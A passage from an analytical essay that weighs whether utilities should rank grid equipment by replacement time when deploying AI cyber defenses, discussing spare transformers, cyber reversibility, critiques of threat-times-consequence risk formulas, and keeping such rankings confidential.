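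But the harm from an outage depends on more than its duration. New York's 1977 blackout lasted 25 hours, and civil unrest may have caused up to 80% of the economic damage. The 2003 blackout lasted longer and affected over five times as many people, but no unrest followed. Johansmeyer concludes that whether people riot depends more on existing grievances than on an outage's length.

How quickly harm grows also decides whether one long outage is worse than many short ones. Suppose two systems serve the same customers. The first fails every year for 2 days, and the second fails once every 20 years for 30 days (all invented figures):

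| How harm grows | First system, per year | Second system, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to days | 2 | 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 |
| With the square of days | 2² = 4 | 30² ÷ 20 = 45 |

The first system causes more harm if every day without power is equally bad, but the second causes about 11 times as much as the first if harm grows with the square of the outage's length, as it might when backup fuel, medicine and savings run out. Ranking by recovery time alone places the second system higher, even if it failed so rarely that the first caused more harm under either assumption.

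Very long blackouts are rare. A 2016 study that Johansmeyer cites found only 34 major blackouts worldwide that lasted more than 100 hours between 1965 and 2015, and natural disasters caused most of them. These figures give defenders some reason to take the objection about frequent short outages seriously, but they don't settle it.

Redundancy is a bigger problem for this premise. Most large substations can lose a transformer without much effect on the grid, and a suitable spare can cut replacement time from years to weeks. Much of the equipment that takes longest to replace could fail without customers noticing.

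A defender can partly fix this by counting spares when estimating replacement time and by checking whether the grid could cope in the meantime. This gives a much better ranking, but it requires an engineering study as well as a list of lead times, so it loses some of the simplicity that made recovery time attractive.

### Does extra digital defense prevent much of the harm?

Steffenson's argument seems to support the first premise but weaken the fourth. If AI is making digital defenses unreliable, any added around a transformer may be unreliable too. He concludes that operators should identify the functions that must not fail and change the engineering so that no digital attack can cause the worst outcomes. He says digital defense is still necessary, but he doesn't propose more of it for equipment that is slow to replace.

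One reply is that a few devices are easier to defend than a whole network. A utility could have people review every alert from the devices that protect its most important transformers, which it couldn't do for every office computer. Extra defense can also be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop every attack. But no published evaluation shows how much equipment such a policy would save.

The benefit also depends on whether an intruder could damage the equipment through a computer. If a transformer has few digital controls, and those can't cause lasting damage, AI monitoring there would prevent almost nothing, however long a replacement takes. CCE removes events that nobody could cause through a computer. A ranking by recovery time needs the same step, and the owner should check the actual connections rather than rely on an old inventory.

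Money for AI defense might also do more good if spent elsewhere, such as on spare transformers. A suitable spare cuts the time to replace a transformer from about 132 weeks to 4, a reduction of 97%. To save as many weeks on average, an AI tool would have to stop 97% of the attacks that would otherwise destroy the transformer. Unlike the AI tool, the spare would also help after a fire, a storm or ordinary wear.

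That comparison leaves out cost. A large transformer can cost $10 million, and a small utility may get an AI tool cheaply or for free. One spare is also little help if an attack ruins several transformers. Steffenson argues that redesign has become more competitive as the cost of tools, analysts and monitoring has risen, but he gives no figures. A utility would have to compare quotes for its own site.

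Even when a spare or a redesign is a better purchase than AI defense, it might take years to arrive or be approved. A utility could use AI defense in the meantime, then move it to other equipment. This is probably the best practical argument for the fourth premise, because it doesn't require AI defense to be the best long-term solution.

ExecutiveGov's *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* describes a recent program that also urges operators to prepare to keep delivering essential services during an attack. Like other calls for resilience, that goal does not determine which system to defend first.

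### Most cyber damage has been reversible

Tom Johansmeyer, a doctoral researcher at the University of Kent who also works in reinsurance, has argued in several papers that people overestimate cyber attacks because they overlook *reversibility*, his term for how easily victims can undo the damage.

Johansmeyer (2023), in *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare*, compares two attacks on energy companies. By his count, Colonial Pipeline was working again within five days of the 2021 ransomware attack. The Syvash wind farm in Ukraine was still out of service nine months after a missile hit it in 2022. He concludes that governments rely too much on deterring cyber attacks and should give more attention to recovering from them.

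Natural disasters have also caused larger financial losses than cyber catastrophes. Johansmeyer (2024), in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, counted 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998, with total losses of about $310 billion. Natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion from 1998 to 2021, nearly 14 times as much. He thinks physical repair is a large part of the reason. Hurricane Ida destroyed more than 22,000 power poles and 5,261 transformers, and crews had to travel to the damage to fix it.

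If he is right, ranking by equipment replacement time prepares for physical damage that cyber attacks rarely cause. CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* makes the similar point that only a handful of cyber attacks have caused such damage.

This objection is serious, but the comparison between Colonial and Syvash gives it less support than it appears to. The ransomware at Colonial hit a billing department and wasn't meant to break the pipeline, while the missile at Syvash was meant to destroy something. The two cases show that ransomware is easier to reverse than an explosion, but not that a cyber attack designed to ruin equipment would be easy to reverse. Stuxnet, which ruined centrifuges, is a counterexample, although Iran replaced them fairly quickly.

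The loss totals have a similar limitation, because natural disasters also destroy homes, roads and crops. Most of the 5,261 transformers damaged by Ida were presumably the small kind near homes, which utilities keep in stock. Crews replaced thousands of them far faster than a factory could build a single large transformer, so Ida is also evidence that stocking interchangeable equipment matters.

Johansmeyer considers a failed attack on Ukraine's grid in April 2022 that included malicious software meant to slow the restoration of service. Had it succeeded, it could have cut off power to 2 million people, but he thinks an outage of a week or more would still have been unlikely. He may be right, but his judgment is untested because the attack failed. TechRadar's *How did Iran manage to knock a UK power generator offline* reports that the generator's shutdown in 2026 lasted four days. That is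 much longer than the cyber-caused blackouts in Ukraine, but short compared with the time it takes to replace a large machine.

He has an interest here too. He studies how exaggerated fears of cyber catastrophe keep investors from backing cyber insurance, and reinsurers would benefit if investors saw the risk as manageable.

His argument is mostly about likelihood. It suggests that cyber attacks will rarely destroy equipment that takes years to replace, but replacement would still take years if one did. Someone who multiplies likelihood by recovery time should therefore assign a lower likelihood to the loss of such equipment, perhaps a much lower one. Someone who ranks by recovery time alone can't use his evidence, which is a good reason not to rank that way.

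### Criticism of multiplying likelihood by consequence

Multiplication has its own critics, mainly people who study terrorism. They usually split likelihood into two parts, threat (the chance that someone attacks) and vulnerability (the chance that the attack succeeds):

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found this formula sound for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, which have long records and well-tested models. It called the formula inadequate for calculating terrorism risk, because the three parts affect one another and attackers respond to what defenders do, for example by switching targets.

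The council notes that estimates can be off by a factor of 3 to 10 or more even in mature fields. That uncertainty alone doesn't make the formula unusable, as long as users state the range and check whether the ranking changes within it.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, lists other problems, including the formula's failure to adjust for correlations between its factors. For example, suppose a utility's only spare transformer is available half the time, and a replacement takes 4 weeks when it is available and 132 weeks when it isn't. An attacker who knows this attacks only when the spare is unavailable, and then has a 2% chance of destroying the transformer. The average chance is 1% and the average replacement time is 68 weeks, so the formula gives an expected loss of 0.01 × 68 = 0.68 weeks. The actual expected loss is 0.5 × 0.02 × 132 =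 1.32 weeks, almost twice as much.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that a reasonable forecast can also lead to a bad allocation. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Without any defense, either attack would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prevent 900,000 deaths by defending heavily against one attack, or 800,000 by defending partly against both.

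A simple analysis says the attacker will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. The expected number of lives saved is then:

- **Defending only against B:** 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- **Defending against both:** 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Spreading the defense is better, even though B is the more likely attack. The example concerns terrorism and uses invented numbers, but an intruder who explores a network before acting also learns which attacks would work.

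Attackers can adapt to a ranking by recovery time as easily as to one by likelihood, by looking for systems the defender ranked low. For example, a utility that put all of its AI monitoring on its slowest-to-replace transformers could leave an easy route to a long outage somewhere else. Defenders should spend some of their budget on lower-ranked systems, whichever measure they use.

Cox prefers a model in which the defender predicts how attackers would respond to each possible defense, then chooses the defense with the best result. This describes the problem better than multiplying risk factors into a single score, but it requires knowing what attackers want and can do, and small utilities usually don't know this. For them, a rough score with ranges that reflect the uncertainty may still be better than nothing.

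### If attackers see the ranking

A list of equipment ranked by replacement time would help anyone who wanted to cause lasting damage. Leaking it would be worse than leaking a list of software flaws, because a utility can patch a flaw in weeks but can't shorten a transformer's replacement time that quickly.

Brown and Cox describe two ways in which attackers could use a defender's ranking. They might avoid whatever ranks highest because they expect strong defenses there, which would make the ranking wrong. Or they might choose the attacks the defender thinks most likely to succeed, in which case the ranking would prove right because the defender made it. A ranking by recovery time is less fragile in one respect, since a transformer takes equally long to replace whether or not anyone has read the list. But because the list would stay accurate, it would also be valuable to an attacker.

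US law protects some of this information. When companies voluntarily give qualifying information to the Department of Homeland Security, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 exempts it from public records requests and limits its use in civil lawsuits. A 2015 amendment to the Federal Power Act lets FERC and the Department of Energy designate certain grid information as critical, which exempts it from public records requests for renewable periods of up to five years.

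These laws limit what governments release, but they can't prevent theft. They also may not cover a list that a utility keeps for itself or gives to an AI company whose tool ranks its alerts. A utility could reduce the risk of exposure by giving the tool only a few broad priority levels, without the replacement times or the reasons behind them. Its contract with the company should also specify who can see the levels and how long the company may keep them.

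Keeping the ranking secret also has a drawback, because outsiders can't check it. Anyone can compare old EPSS scores with later attacks, but outsiders couldn't tell whether a confidential list had missed a spare or used an outdated quote. The National Research Council criticized the Department of Homeland Security because many of its risk models were too complex for users to understand or test.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and some national totals, let independent reviewers with clearance check the site data, and keep the list confidential. Brown and Cox suggest that credible information about defenses can make an attack look less worthwhile, so a utility might benefit from announcing that it has spares without saying where they are or which equipment lacks them.

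A national ranking would also be hard to produce. The federal government has spent years trying to list the country's most important infrastructure, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that these efforts "have borne little fruit." The government would have to collect replacement times as well, and keep them secret.

### Replacing, multiplying or breaking ties

Ranking by recovery time alone is the hardest of the three versions to defend. It would give top priority to a transformer that no cyberattack could damage, and it leaves out evidence such as Johansmeyer's. Excluding such equipment would fix the first problem, but the ranking would still leave out that evidence.

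Giving likelihood less weight, without dropping it, has some official precedent. According to the National Research Council, the Federal Emergency Management Agency cut the weight of threat from 0.20 to 0.10 in some homeland security grants so that priorities would depend less on assumptions about attackers. CISA also seems to want both likelihood and consequences considered. Andersen said in September that government and industry must put limited resources toward the gravest potential consequences, according to MeriTalk. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that the agency now focuses on the assets that adversaries are most likely to target and on the "crown jewels" whose loss would do the most damage. Neither account mentions recovery time as a criterion.

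Multiplying likelihood by duration makes the most sense in principle, because it can use evidence about both. But the results are only as reliable as the likelihood estimates, which are worst for the rare attacks that matter most here. A defender should try a range of likelihoods and be suspicious of any ranking that changes within it. When the ranking does change, it may be sensible to put the system that takes longer to replace first, at least if losing it would interrupt service or leave the grid fragile.

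Using recovery time only to break ties between systems in the same breach-likelihood group requires the fewest assumptions. But a crucial transformer in a low-likelihood group would still rank below every system in a higher group, however long it took to replace.

Each version would need different information from evaluations of AI defense tools:

| Role of recovery time | What an evaluation would need to measure |
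| --- | --- |
| Replaces likelihood | How well the tool protects slow-to-replace equipment once an intruder is already inside |
| Multiplies likelihood | How much the tool lowers the chance of losing each kind of equipment, and how uncertain that figure is |
| Breaks ties | How well the tool finds flaws or intruders, with separate results for the systems around slow-to-replace equipment |

Putting recovery time first wouldn't require anyone to estimate how often intruders get in. It would also make most current scores for cyber defense tools nearly irrelevant, since a tool could be excellent at finding flaws in office software and useless at protecting a power transformer.

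Estimating how much a tool reduces the likelihood of a breach would take more than a fixed set of simulated attacks, because real attackers can study the defenses and choose another target. Even a good simulation would measure only how often the tool stops an attempted attack, so the defender would also need to estimate how often attackers will try.

Utilities could use recovery time as a tie-breaker with evaluations much like today's, provided developers reported results by type of equipment and not only as a total. A utility choosing between two tools that each find 90% of test flaws could then see whether one of them misses most of the flaws in protection devices.
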